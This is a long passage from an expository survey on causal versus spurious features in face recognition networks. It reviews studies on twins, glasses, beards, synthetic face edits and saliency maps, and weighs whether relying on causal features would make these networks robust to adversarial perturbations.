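A dataset's design can introduce confounders. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu et al., 2026) describes an earlier collection of 455 same-person pairs and 455 twin pairs. The faces in each same-person pair came from two separate news photographs, while those in each twin pair came from a single photograph. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups by checking whether the lighting and camera matched, without comparing the faces. The best classifier reached just over 72% accuracy, but it is unknown how much of that came from the faces.

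Interventions can also overturn conclusions drawn from existing photographs. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) compared a test on existing photographs with one on synthetic faces that varied chosen attributes. Skin colour appeared to significantly affect the algorithms' errors in the test on photographs. It had no significant effect in the synthetic test, but age, hair length and facial hair did affect errors. One weakness of the synthetic test is that an edit meant to change one attribute sometimes changed others too.

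Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause. Faces need a slightly wider definition. If Ben always chooses to shave his head, the correlation between his shaved head and his identity is neither chance nor confounding, but his facial structure doesn't produce it. A spurious feature of a face is therefore any property that correlates with a person's identity in the data but isn't produced by their facial structure. Two interventions help to identify such a feature. Photographing somebody else with the same styling, place and camera preserves it, and photographing the same person with a different styling, place and camera removes it.

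The graph has no arrow from the image back to identity, because drawing a mole on Anna's photograph doesn't turn her into somebody else. Strictly speaking, then, a "causal feature" is an effect of the face rather than a cause of identity. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf calls predicting causes from effects anticausal learning, and suggests that adversarial examples should be harder to find when a network predicts effects from causes. Face recognition lacks this advantage because it predicts identity from the image, which an attacker can change without changing the face.

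### Three meanings of "causal feature"

In the structural sense, a causal feature is a property of the image that the person's facial structure produces, such as the shape of the jaw. This excludes background details such as the grey wall.

A feature is causal in the stability sense if its relation to identity stays the same across settings. Arjovsky and colleagues use this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), where the standard example is a network that learns to recognise cows by green pasture and camels by beige desert. Their method compares data from several settings to find features that predict the label equally well in all of them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) states the underlying assumption that causally relevant inputs have a stable relation to the label.

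Structural features are often stable, but not always, and stable features are not always structural. If Ben shaves his head for every photograph, his baldness is stable but not structural. Eye colour is structural, but it can disappear in infrared images. Comparing settings therefore finds structural features only if no habit persists across all of them. A practical definition combines both senses by treating a causal feature as a property of the image that the person's facial structure produces and that persists when setting, styling and camera change.

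In the output sense, a feature is causal if changing it changes what the model does. Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, give a common measure of this for a property C that is either present (1) or absent (0):

effect of C = E[ f(image) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(image) | do(C = 0) ]

where f is the model's output and E is the average over images. For a face recognition system, let f be 1 if it accepts the person and 0 if it does not. Suppose it accepts none of 100 impostors' photographs as the target, but accepts 95 of them once an attacker has added an adversarial perturbation. The effect of the perturbation is then 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Every perturbation that changes a decision is causal in this sense, and a successful attack may have a larger effect than any feature of the face.

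The output sense is useful for finding out what a network responds to. *Causal Representation Learning for Context-Aware Face Transfer* (2021), for instance, uses it to estimate how much expression and head pose affect a numerical representation of a face. But the claim that causal features bring robustness requires the structural or stability sense. Every feature a network relies on affects its output, so in the output sense every network already relies only on causal features.

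The output sense also depends on the observer. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) define the visual cause of a behaviour as the information in an image that, when edited, changes the behaviour. They applied this to people by asking annotators whether edited pictures of handwritten digits showed, for example, a 7. If the behaviour is a person's answer to "are these the same face?", a change of two grey levels has no effect. The same change can therefore be causal for a network but not for a person.

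Many papers don't state which meaning they use. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined the criteria for calling a correlation spurious in 287 papers. The most common criterion (44%) was that the correlation fails to hold on new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or unlike what a human would use (18%), and a paper could use more than one. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition.

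Some authors combine different meanings of "causal feature". Moraffah and colleagues also apply the term to a label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For a photograph, that would include the lighting. A dark patch below the eyebrow can mean deep-set eyes or a lamp overhead, so knowing the lighting helps a network judge the structure of the face, even though the lighting is not a feature of the person. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, use the term for features that they estimate from attacked images and that are associated with correct predictions. Because they use robustness to identify causal features, their results can't independently test whether causal features are robust.

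### Causal features can be fragile, and spurious ones robust

Whether a feature is causal depends on where it comes from. Whether it is robust depends on how far an attacker can shift it within the perturbation budget. All four combinations are possible:

| | Robust to small pixel changes | Reversible by small pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Bone structure, such as the width of the jaw | Fine skin texture, such as pores and faint lines |
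| **Spurious** | A constant hairstyle, such as a heavy dark fringe | A camera's faint noise pattern |

Skin is part of the face, so its texture is causal, but pores may differ from the surrounding skin by only a few grey levels. An attacker could erase them, or draw in somebody else's, without a visible change. Camera sensors also leave a faint fixed pattern in their pictures. If all of Anna's photographs come from one phone, that pattern correlates with her identity, and it is as easy to alter as the pores. A dark fringe differs from a forehead by dozens of grey levels over hundreds of pixels, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 levels cannot remove it.

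The table describes patterns in the picture, not how a network measures them. A network could measure the jaw in a way that faint pixel changes disturb, and that measurement would be non-robust even though the jaw's outline is robust. Robustness also depends on the kind of attacker. An attacker who can only change pixel values slightly can't remove a fringe, but one standing in front of the camera can hide it with a wig.

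Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) conclude instead in *CausalAdv* that adversarial vulnerability originates in a network's focus on spurious correlations. They divide the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not. They consider it reasonable to assume that a perturbation changes only factors irrelevant to the label, since it doesn't change a person's decision. This assumption removes the top right cell of the table. But altering the pores in an image also leaves a human observer's decision unchanged, even though the pores came from the person's face. An invisible change therefore shows that people don't rely on the altered pattern, which need not be spurious.

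Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show mathematically that protection against attacks can increase reliance on spurious features. In their model, a linear score uses core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. An attacker can shift the score by at most the budget times a measure of the size of the weights, which for an ℓ2 budget is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

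Suppose a core and a spurious feature nearly always agree. A score with a weight of 1 on the core feature alone has size 1. A score with a weight of ½ on each feature gives almost the same answers, but its size is √(¼ + ¼), or 0.71, so the largest shift an attacker can cause falls by 29%. The spurious feature helps because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the measure is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the linear account. This sum is 1 for both scores, so the spurious feature gives no benefit. But if the spurious feature varies on a scale twice as large, a weight of ¼ has the same effect as ½ did before, and the sum falls to 0.75. A hairstyle that strongly changes many pixels is such a feature. The effect is not limited to linear models, since Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks that classify objects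 and birds relied more on backgrounds.

### Spectacles, beards and scars

Spectacles that someone wears every day are a spurious feature, though less obviously so than the grey wall. Short sight usually comes from the length of the eyeball, so anatomy is one reason the person wears them. They still fail the second part of the definition, because they disappear when the person changes their styling. A network that relies on them can fail to recognise the owner without them, and may be more likely to mistake other people with similar frames for the owner.

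A feature can be spurious for one task but not for another. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spuriosity Rankings* that flowers are a correct cue for recognising a daisy but a spurious one for recognising a butterfly. In a face dataset, they found that glasses served as a cue for the label "Indian", and a suit and tie for "male". Glasses would be a correct cue for a program that checks whether passport applicants have taken theirs off.

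A beard has to be treated as two features, its presence and its growth pattern. Its presence is spurious because it is a styling choice that shaving can change. The growth pattern, meaning where hair can grow on the face and how densely, depends on the person's skin and persists from one beard to the next. It is therefore causal, but it is visible only some of the time. A full beard also hides the jaw, which is another causal feature.

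A scar is a causal feature even though the person was not born with it, because it belongs to the skin and remains when they change their clothes, the room or the camera. Make-up can hide a scar, but the same is true of freckles, which are also causal. However, a scar helps to identify someone only when both pictures being compared were taken after the injury. If the person enrolled before the injury, the scar makes their current face differ from the one on file.

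### Surgery and ageing

Cosmetic surgery intervenes on facial structure itself. Surgeons can change a nose and leave the rest of the face alone, so comparing photographs from before and after shows how much a network's score depends on the nose. Varghaei, Abraham-Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with AdaFace in *Automated Assessment of Aesthetic Outcomes in Facial Plastic Surgery*. At a threshold that falsely matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people, AdaFace matched 99.5% of before-and-after pairs from patients who had only had nose surgery, and 99.6% in a wider group of 1,259 patients with various procedures.

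These figures may overstate how much of the match came from the unaltered parts of the face. The researchers took the pictures from surgeons' Instagram accounts and favoured surgeons who presented their photographs consistently. The two pictures of each patient were therefore probably taken in the same room, with the same camera and similar lighting, which would raise their similarity regardless of how the nose changed. A fairer test would compare each patient's earlier picture with a later one taken elsewhere.

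Whether the system should match the two pictures depends on what "the same person" means. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) excludes interventions on the label or its causes from its definition of an attack, because these change the correct answer. If identity means the legal person, surgery does not change the label, and a bank should still accept its customer. If it means a particular appearance, as in a search for an actor's double, surgery changes the label, and a rejection could be correct. The operator has to choose between these definitions because the causal graph does not determine which one applies.

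Ageing needs a similar decision about time. The graph treats age as a separate influence on the image, but age also changes the structure, so an arrow from age to structure would be more accurate. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) asks whether a person in a photograph would have grey hair if they were old. An edit that raised the age but kept the hair brown would not answer that question. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Where and How to Attack?* that changing one variable inevitably changes its effects. "Holding the other factors fixed" must therefore mean fixing only those that age does not influence.

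The proportions of a child's face are causal features today, but they will be different in ten years. Passport checks need features that survive a large age gap between the photo and the traveller, as *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship* (2018) notes. A one-day conference pass doesn't need such lasting features and could even use a black eye, which is part of the face and will last the day.

### Identical twins

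Identical twins have almost the same facial structure, so if one replaces the other and everything else stays the same, the image barely changes and there is little for a causal feature to capture. Zang and colleagues cite a 2022 NIST test in which most algorithms accepted one twin as the other in 98% to 99% of comparisons, and the best did so in 47.5%. The test used thresholds that let one unrelated person in 10,000 pass.

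These errors can occur without an attacker or a spurious feature, since even a network that relied entirely on bone structure would make them. If "the same person" meant "the same facial structure", most of them would not be errors, but no bank would accept that definition.

Spurious features can be better than causal ones at telling twins apart. When Zang and colleagues collected photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins, they could label the pictures most reliably if the twins played for different sports teams, held different offices or had distinguishing marks. A team shirt would identify a twin correctly until the twins swapped shirts. At a twins' festival, where siblings often coordinate their hair, clothes and jewellery, such clues would mostly fail.

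The causal features that remain are small. Twins generally have moles and freckles in different places, and their faces tend to diverge with age. In an experiment Zang and colleagues describe, 25 people judged whether pairs of pictures showed one person or a pair of twins, and they were right 93% of the time on average. They cited moles, scars or freckles for over 40% of the pairs they judged correctly, but for only 15% of those they got wrong. Of the 80 celebrity pairs, 43 had a mark that could distinguish them, but Zang and colleagues find that current networks don't use such marks.

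Some of these marks are visible in a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, but fine ones need a higher resolution. An earlier program compared facial marks directly, using festival photographs with an average of 567 pixels between the pupils, about five times the width of the crop. Its equal error rate was still about 27%, so a bank with twins among its customers would need a further check, such as a passcode.

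## Experiments on which features models use

Researchers have looked for spurious features in embeddings, error rates and saliency maps. These methods can show that a feature is present or that it is correlated with errors. To show that a feature changes a model's decision, researchers have to intervene on the feature and compare the results, which for faces usually means using synthetic images.

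### Reading attributes out of an embedding

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, tested what a program can learn about a photograph from its embedding alone. They trained a second network to predict attributes such as "wearing a hat" from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings. The labels covered 113 attributes and came from LFW and from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity pictures. None of the people in the test pictures appeared in the training pictures.

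The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on pictures with and without the attribute, so guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy exceeded 90% for 39 attributes with at least one of the two networks. For another 35, it exceeded 90% only on the half of the pictures the program was most confident about. The table gives some of the results for CelebA.

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
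|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| No beard | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Blond hair | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| High cheekbones | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

Styling was easier to read than face shape. This is surprising, because training rewards a network for ignoring whatever changes between photographs of the same person. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since people agree more readily on whether someone is wearing a hat than on whether someone has an oval face.

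Some of the high figures may also come from correlations between attributes. Suppose half the people in a collection are women, 80% of the women wear lipstick and none of the men do. A program that can only tell women from men could answer "lipstick" for every woman and "no lipstick" for every man. It would be right about all the wearers and about 83% of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 92% without detecting any lipstick. The measured figures for lipstick were 92.8% with FaceNet and 91.4% with ArcFace. In the experiment, the program also detected neckties from ArcFace embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 82.1%, although ArcFace's crop normally ends near the chin. It was probably inferring them from the wearer's sex and age. The results for glasses are more convincing, because both sexes wear them.

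An attribute can be easy to read and still have little influence on a match. The cosine between two embeddings a and b of length one is

cos θ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

Suppose one of these coordinates averages +0.1 for people in glasses and −0.1 for people without, and otherwise varies by about 0.044, the typical size of a coordinate. Its sign then correctly indicates whether someone is wearing glasses in about 99% of pictures. If both pictures show glasses, the coordinate adds 0.01 to the cosine on average, and if only one does, it subtracts 0.01. Taking off the glasses in one picture lowers the cosine by only 0.02, which would rarely change a decision. If the averages were +0.3 and −0.3, the glasses would be at least as easy to detect, but taking them off would lower the cosine by 0.18.

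High accuracy at reading an attribute doesn't distinguish between these cases. It does suggest that the attribute has some influence, because the cosine uses every coordinate and no later layer can discard the unwanted ones. Failure to read an attribute is even weaker evidence. The program could not reliably tell outdoor pictures from indoor ones, but it had only 173 outdoor pictures to learn from.

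### Error rates with and without an attribute

If glasses or hairstyles influence matching, error rates may differ between pictures with and without them. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, looked for such differences across 47 attributes, using 3.3 million photographs of about 9,100 people. They tested versions of FaceNet and ArcFace that differed only in the training loss. The table shows the false non-match rate when one in 1,000 comparisons between different people is wrongly accepted as a match.

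| Attribute | FaceNet, with | FaceNet, without | ArcFace, with | ArcFace, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 55.6% | 30.4% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 43.2% | 29.2% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| Fringe | 45.5% | 32.0% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| No beard | 38.0% | 31.1% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Wavy hair | 41.0% | 34.2% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Necktie | 19.7% | 41.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% |

Some groups were much larger than others, which can distort a comparison. For each attribute, the researchers therefore drew random control groups, six the size of the group with the attribute and six the size of the group without it. Differences between random groups cannot come from the attribute, so if the control groups' error rates differed by more than 10%, the researchers treated the result as invalid. For example, ArcFace's error rate was 16.7% for Asian faces and 6.8% for others, but the control groups also differed by about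 17%, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

This check accounts for group size but not for correlated attributes. The necktie result passed it, even though a network that sees little below the chin can hardly be using the tie. Terhörst and colleagues suggest that people who wear ties in public, such as celebrities, are often photographed from the front and in good light. They hesitate over this explanation because the result passed the check. Passing shouldn't count against the explanation, because the random groups mix tie wearers and well-lit portraits with everyone else.

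Faces with beards had fewer errors, although a beard hides part of the face. The researchers suggest that people keep their beards for years and that networks have learned to use them. That would be a clear case of reliance on a spurious feature, but they did not test this explanation. Sex may explain part of the difference, because the group without beards includes nearly all the women, and ArcFace's error rate was higher for women (8.0%) than for men (7.1%). It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the rate for bearded faces was 5.6%, well below the rate for men in general. Age or picture quality might explain the rest.

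Glasses raised ArcFace's error rate by about 40%. They may have hidden useful parts of the face, or people may have changed their frames between photographs. The study computed each error rate on pictures that all had glasses or all lacked them, so it doesn't show how a person's score changes when they take their glasses off.

### Mapping the picture

*Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Samhi and colleagues, 2025) mapped which parts of a picture contribute to a match. The researchers compared pairs of photographs of the same person and calculated the gradient of the similarity score at each position in a network's early layers. They multiplied the positive gradients by the activity at each position to locate the areas that raised the score. A separate program divided each picture into 19 classes, such as nose, hair and background,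 and the researchers added up the activated area in each. They did this for 1,000 celebrities and nine networks. The table gives the lowest and highest shares across the networks.

| Region | Share of all activated area | Share of the most activated 1% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Face, apart from separately labelled features | 50.8–59.6% | 48.5–56.6% |
| Nose | 8.0–12.0% | 18.6–29.7% |
| Hair | 7.5–12.8% | 3.2–8.3% |
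| Background | 7.5–12.7% | 3.8–8.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.9–1.2% | 0.7–1.4% |

Hair and background together made up between 16% and 25% of the activated area, depending on the network. Faintly and strongly activated pixels count equally toward this figure, so it does not measure how much hair and background contributed to the decision. Among the most activated pixels, the combined share of hair and background fell to between 7% and 17%.

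A region's share also depends on how much of the picture it fills. Glasses account for only about 1% of the most activated pixels on average, partly because most people in the pictures do not wear them. The study gives separate figures for ten people, and for three of them the share was 7% to 15%.

The choice of layers also limits the conclusions. Deep layers produce very coarse maps, in one case only three by three values, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues used layers near the input. These respond to simple patterns such as edges, including edges in the background, and later layers may discard some of that information.

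To check their maps, the researchers blacked out the 1% of pixels that one network's map ranked highest and measured the effect on all nine networks. The average cosine fell by 0.115, compared with 0.029 for random pixels. The maps therefore identify pixels that matter, even for other networks. But the researchers did not black out the hair or the background separately, so the shares for those regions remain unconfirmed.

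They also conclude that networks use different areas for different people. On a 0-to-1 scale, the average overlap was between 0.20 and 0.57 for maps of the same person, depending on the network and layer, and between 0.04 and 0.13 for maps of different people. This is suggestive, but the researchers had rotated and shifted each person's pictures to match one reference picture of that person, which may explain some of the greater overlap.

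### Changing synthetic faces

Photographing thousands of people with and without each attribute would be slow and expensive, so researchers use image generators. A generator turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a realistic picture of a face. To change hair length, for example, researchers first collect ratings of hair length for many generated faces. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the rating from the latent code, which gives a direction n in which the predicted hair length rises. Moving the code along that direction changes the hair:

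z′ = z + s · n

where z is the original code, z′ is the new one and s sets the size of the change.

The directions for different attributes overlap. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, shortening the hair in this way also made faces look more masculine. The researchers replaced n with a direction v perpendicular to the directions for all the other attributes. Moving along v changes the predicted hair length but not the predicted gender, and it removed the unwanted change in the examples they show.

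The study used this method to make 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. It then tested two networks that classify faces as male or female. Both made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair, while hair length made almost no difference for men. This is good evidence that the networks used hair length to judge gender. It doesn't show that a face recognition network uses hair to judge identity, and the researchers write that extending the method to recognition would need further work.

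A synthetic face has no true gender or age, because it doesn't depict a real person. The study therefore collected five human ratings per picture for each attribute, about 520,000 in total, and treated the average as the correct answer. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, the study counted the face as male.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, generated 600 synthetic people and made 17 pictures of each, varying head pose, lighting, expression or apparent age one at a time. They combined the 10,200 pictures into 48,000 pairs, 12,000 meant to show one person and 36,000 meant to show two. Nine people judged whether each pair showed the same person, on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other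 five. Including ratings of single pictures, the study used 555,000 human judgements.

The researchers tested two networks trained with ArcFace's method and one trained with SphereFace's. Similarity between pictures of the same synthetic person fell as the head turned up to 30 degrees away from the camera. Changes in expression, lighting and age also lowered it, but pose and expression had more effect than the other two. Because the researchers changed these factors themselves, the results are stronger evidence that the factors influence the networks than a difference in error rates between groups of photographs would be. The networks were still sensitive to pose, lighting and expression, which are not part of facial structure, whereas ageing does change that structure.

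The study did not vary glasses, hair or background, the features most likely to set one person's photographs apart. Its synthetic people mostly kept the same hairstyle across pictures, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have used it to recognise them. When they used another program to remove the hair, they found similar trends. This suggests that hair did not drive the results of their comparisons between demographic groups, but it doesn't measure how much hair contributes to a match.

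### Searching for the edit that does most damage

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, a 2023 study, did include glasses. They searched for combinations of changes in glasses, pose, age, smile and gender that would make a network mistake a synthetic person for someone else. Each attribute i had a limit εᵢ, chosen so that the edited face would still look like the same person. The changes δᵢ had to satisfy

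(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

An edit that uses the full limit on glasses leaves nothing for the other attributes, so the share that the search gives to each attribute indicates which changes mislead the network most effectively.

The researchers attacked one picture each of 5,000 synthetic people from a collection of 100,000. ArcFace still matched 84.9% of the edited faces to the right person. Two versions of FaceNet, trained on different collections, matched 76.9% and 71.0%. For all three networks, the largest share of the search's budget went to changing glasses, and the smallest shares went to smile and gender. The researchers conclude that the networks rely disproportionately on whether someone is wearing glasses.

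That conclusion depends on the limits for the five attributes, which the researchers set by looking at generated pictures. These limits allowed glasses to appear, disappear or change colour. The ranking might have been different if they had allowed smaller changes to the glasses or larger ones to the smile. They also did not ask independent judges whether the edited faces still showed the same person. They acknowledge that some edits could change the person's identity when the search had at least twice the original budget. The ranking is therefore reasonable evidence that changing glasses can affect a match, but weaker evidence that glasses matter more than pose or age.

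Even the effect of glasses has two possible explanations. The network may treat the frames as part of the person's identity, or the frames may hide or distort the area around the eyes. Likewise, in the sunglasses experiment described earlier, sunglasses in the gallery photographs may have restored accuracy because they matched those in the other picture, or because both pictures then lacked the same part of the face.

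### When an edit changes more than intended

All these experiments depend on the generator changing only the requested attribute. Generators learn from photographs in which attributes occur together, so editing one can change others. If people with glasses were older on average in those photographs, adding glasses might also age the skin. A drop in similarity would then come partly from ageing, and the experiment would overstate the effect of the glasses. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their directions still mix attributes to some extent.

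*Towards causal benchmarking* gives two real examples. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard too. The beard could have helped the networks recognise him as male and so hidden the effect of his longer hair, which may be why hair length seemed not to affect the errors for men. Making dark-skinned men look female also tended to add earrings, which could have helped the networks classify the resulting faces as women.

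Human ratings can correct for the beards. The judges rated facial hair in every picture, so the researchers could fit a formula that predicts errors from all the rated attributes together. In its simplest form it is

error = β₀ + β₁ · (long hair) + β₂ · (beard) + …

Here β₁ estimates the effect of long hair among faces with the same beard rating. This works only if the data include some long-haired men without beards and some short-haired men with beards, because no formula could separate the effects of two attributes that always changed together.

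The ratings could not correct for the earrings, because nobody had asked the judges about them. The researchers noticed the problem only after collecting the ratings. They could add earrings to the next round, but nobody can know that a list of attributes is complete. The judges in Liang and colleagues' study rated apparent age, expression, gender and skin colour in single pictures, but not hair or beards.

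Changes that people cannot see are harder to deal with. An edit produces a new picture, so almost any pixel may change slightly, and adversarial perturbations show that slight changes can reverse a match. Accidental changes from adding glasses should do much less harm than an attack of the same size, because they are not computed to mislead the network. Still, human judges can confirm only that the two pictures look the same apart from the glasses. Researchers could estimate the effect of unseen changes by changing the latent code by the same amount in ways that judges do not notice, and measuring how much the score moves.

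Human ratings therefore address the objection well for visible attributes that the judges rate, but not for overlooked attributes or invisible changes. They are also an imperfect standard for identity, because a shared hairstyle can mislead judges as well as networks.

### What a tight crop leaves in the picture

The standard face crop removes most of the background, along with the person's shoulders and clothes. A network cannot use what has been removed, so the background a person usually appears against should matter less in face recognition than backgrounds did in the object recognition experiments with cows and camels. The crop still includes fringes, beards, glasses and make-up, as well as the light on the face and the camera's noise pattern.

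Borsukiewicz and colleagues used pictures that still contained necks and some clothing, so a system with a tighter crop would probably show a smaller share for the background. Liang and colleagues turned everything outside the head white, partly to stop the background from influencing the human judges. Neither study compared tight and loose crops of the same pictures, so neither measured how much spurious information cropping removes.

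Among the styling features in these studies, glasses have the strongest evidence of influence. A program could detect glasses from embeddings, error rates were higher among people who wore them, and editing them was an effective way to mislead three networks. The evidence for hair and beards comes mainly from attribute readings and correlations. The evidence for backgrounds is weaker still because it rests on maps of early layers.

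The studies also provide little evidence on whether a shared spurious feature makes two different people look alike to a network. Most of the interventions changed one person's appearance and measured how far the score fell, which is more relevant to false rejections than to false acceptances. Researchers could give pairs of different people the same glasses, fringe and lighting and measure how far their cosine similarity rises. A rise of 0.02 would hardly matter at the threshold of 0.284 used for the ArcFace model in RobFR, but a rise of 0.18 would take two strangers who started near zero more than halfway to a match.

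## Would relying on causal features make face recognition robust?

Glasses and other styling can influence a match, so it is tempting to conclude that a network that judged only the face itself would resist attack. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Face recognition networks use features that facial structure does not produce, such as glasses.
2. Attacks succeed by altering those spurious features.
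3. An attacker cannot alter the features that facial structure produces while staying within the perturbation budget.
4. Training can make a network use only the features that facial structure produces.

Premises 3 and 4 would be enough for the conclusion, because an attacker who cannot change anything a network uses cannot change its decision. Premises 1 and 2 explain why present networks fail and why different training should help. Experiments support premise 1, at least for glasses, although they don't show how much of a typical match depends on glasses. The other three premises have weaker support.

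### Whether attacks work through spurious features

Zhang and colleagues make an explicit case for premise 2. In their causal graph, content and style together produce a picture, and only content determines the label. Content and style are independent in general, but a particular picture links them. Suppose a face looks narrow in a photograph. The person may have a narrow face, or they may have turned their head. Learning that they turned their head makes a narrow face less likely. Once the picture is known, pose therefore carries information about the person, and a network can reduce its training error by using it. In symbols,

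P(label | picture) = Σ P(s | picture) · P(label | picture, s)

where the sum runs over the possible styles s. An attack could change either factor. Zhang and colleagues argue that a faint perturbation cannot change the style much, so it must exploit the second factor, which links style to the label.

This works only because Zhang and colleagues assume that an invisible change leaves content alone, which the earlier example of pores contradicts. They could reply that the task is to agree with human judgement, so skin texture that nobody notices is not content. Premises 2 and 3 would then be true almost by definition, because an invisible change can't alter what people see. But premise 4 would be much harder to satisfy, since training would have to make a network judge faces using only the features people use.

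The evidence for premise 1 also gives little support to premise 2. It concerns glasses, hair and beards, which are large and usually contrast strongly with the skin. Attacks on undefended face networks need to change pixels by only one or two grey levels, which is too little to remove a pair of glasses from a picture. Premise 2 could still hold if the attack only has to make the network detect glasses that are not there, but a similar attack could make it detect a wider jaw, which would undermine premise 3.

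### Whether an attacker can change causal features

Premise 3 is true of some features in the picture but not of a network's estimates of them. Suppose brightness at the edge of someone's jaw falls from 180 to 60 over three pixels, or 40 grey levels per pixel. A simple program could place the edge where brightness crosses 120. An attacker who changes pixel values by two levels would move that point by 2/40, or 0.05 pixels. If the jaw is 70 pixels wide and the attacker shifts both edges outwards, the measured width grows by about 0.14%.

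A face recognition network has such a program only if training happens to produce one. It may instead combine faint evidence from thousands of pixel values. If its estimate of the jaw's width behaves like the random linear score described earlier, an attacker can change the estimate drastically without moving the jaw in the picture. Nakkiran's network that had memorised wrong labels had the same problem, even though the brightness of its black and white pictures was a robust feature.

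Cai and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt premise 3. They consider a quantity y with a cause x₁ and an effect x₂, where x₂ also depends on a third quantity x₃. With every coefficient set to one, the relations are

y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = y + x₃ + noise

If the two noise terms vary equally, the best linear prediction of y is

½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₃

When x₃ rises by one, x₂ also rises by one, so the prediction stays the same. But if an attacker raises only x₂ by one, the prediction rises by ½, although y has not changed. A predictor that used only the cause x₁ would be safe from this attack.

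For a face, y could be the real width of the jaw, x₂ its width in the picture, and x₃ the camera's distance from the face. Moving the camera changes x₂ and x₃ together, and a network that can judge the distance will correct for the change. Editing the picture misleads the network because it changes only x₂. A safe x₁ would have to be a cause of the jaw's width, such as the person's genes, but a photograph contains only effects of facial structure. In Cai and colleagues' terms, every causal feature of a face is therefore open to attack.

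The best reply is that a network could learn to measure facial structure as reliably as the program that locates the edge of the jaw. That would protect against small pixel changes, but the protection would come from how reliably the network measures, so an equally reliable measurement of a fringe would resist the same attacker.

Premise 3 is even weaker when the attacker is standing in front of a camera. The attacker can cover causal features, as the forehead patches did, and this is often enough for dodging. To impersonate someone, the attacker can show the camera an accurate portrait of the target, which even a network that relied entirely on facial structure would accept.

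### CausalAdv: a second task for adversarial training

Premise 4 depends on whether training can make a network use only causal features. Researchers have proposed several training methods based on causal reasoning and tested them mostly on handwritten digits and small pictures of objects.

CausalAdv, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds a second task to ordinary adversarial training. The last internal layer produces a list of numbers, and the final classifier responds only to certain directions in it. Zhang and colleagues treat the remaining directions as style and add random noise to represent its unknown variation. A second classifier learns to predict the label from style, on both attacked and ordinary pictures. The two classifiers share the earlier layers, so the second task also changes the features that the main classifier uses. The aim is to make style relate to the label in the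 same way under attack as on ordinary pictures.

This differs from what premise 4 requires. The method is meant to make the link between style and label survive an attack, not to remove style from the network. The main experiments don't test whether the remaining directions contain pose, lighting or background. The method also assumes that content and style are independent before the image is observed. That assumption fails if someone in a face dataset always wears glasses, which is the type of correlation the argument is about.

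On CIFAR-10, CausalAdv raised accuracy under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8 grey levels from 51.9% to 54.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.6% to 80.4%. These figures are from each network's best point during training. At the end of training, the gain under attack was larger, from 46.4% to 51.8%, because networks often lose robustness late in adversarial training and the second task reduced this loss.

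Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. They added the method's own training objective to the attack, which lowered accuracy only from 51.8% to 51.7%. This was a weak test, because running the standard attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy much further, to 48.1%.

### What an instrumental variable is

Two other methods use instrumental variables, a tool from economics. To estimate how much a year of education raises earnings, comparing people with more and less education is misleading, because ability and family background affect both education and earnings. Economists therefore look for an instrumental variable, which is something that changes education but has no other connection with earnings. Kim and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on causal features, give David Card's example of how close someone grew up to a college.

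In the simplest case, if people who grew up near a college have half a year more education on average and earn 4% more, each year of education raises earnings by about 8%. Ability and family background do not distort this result, provided they are the same on average near colleges and far from them. That condition is the method's weak point. If richer families tend to live near colleges, the estimated effect of education would include the effect of family wealth.

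### Noise as an instrument

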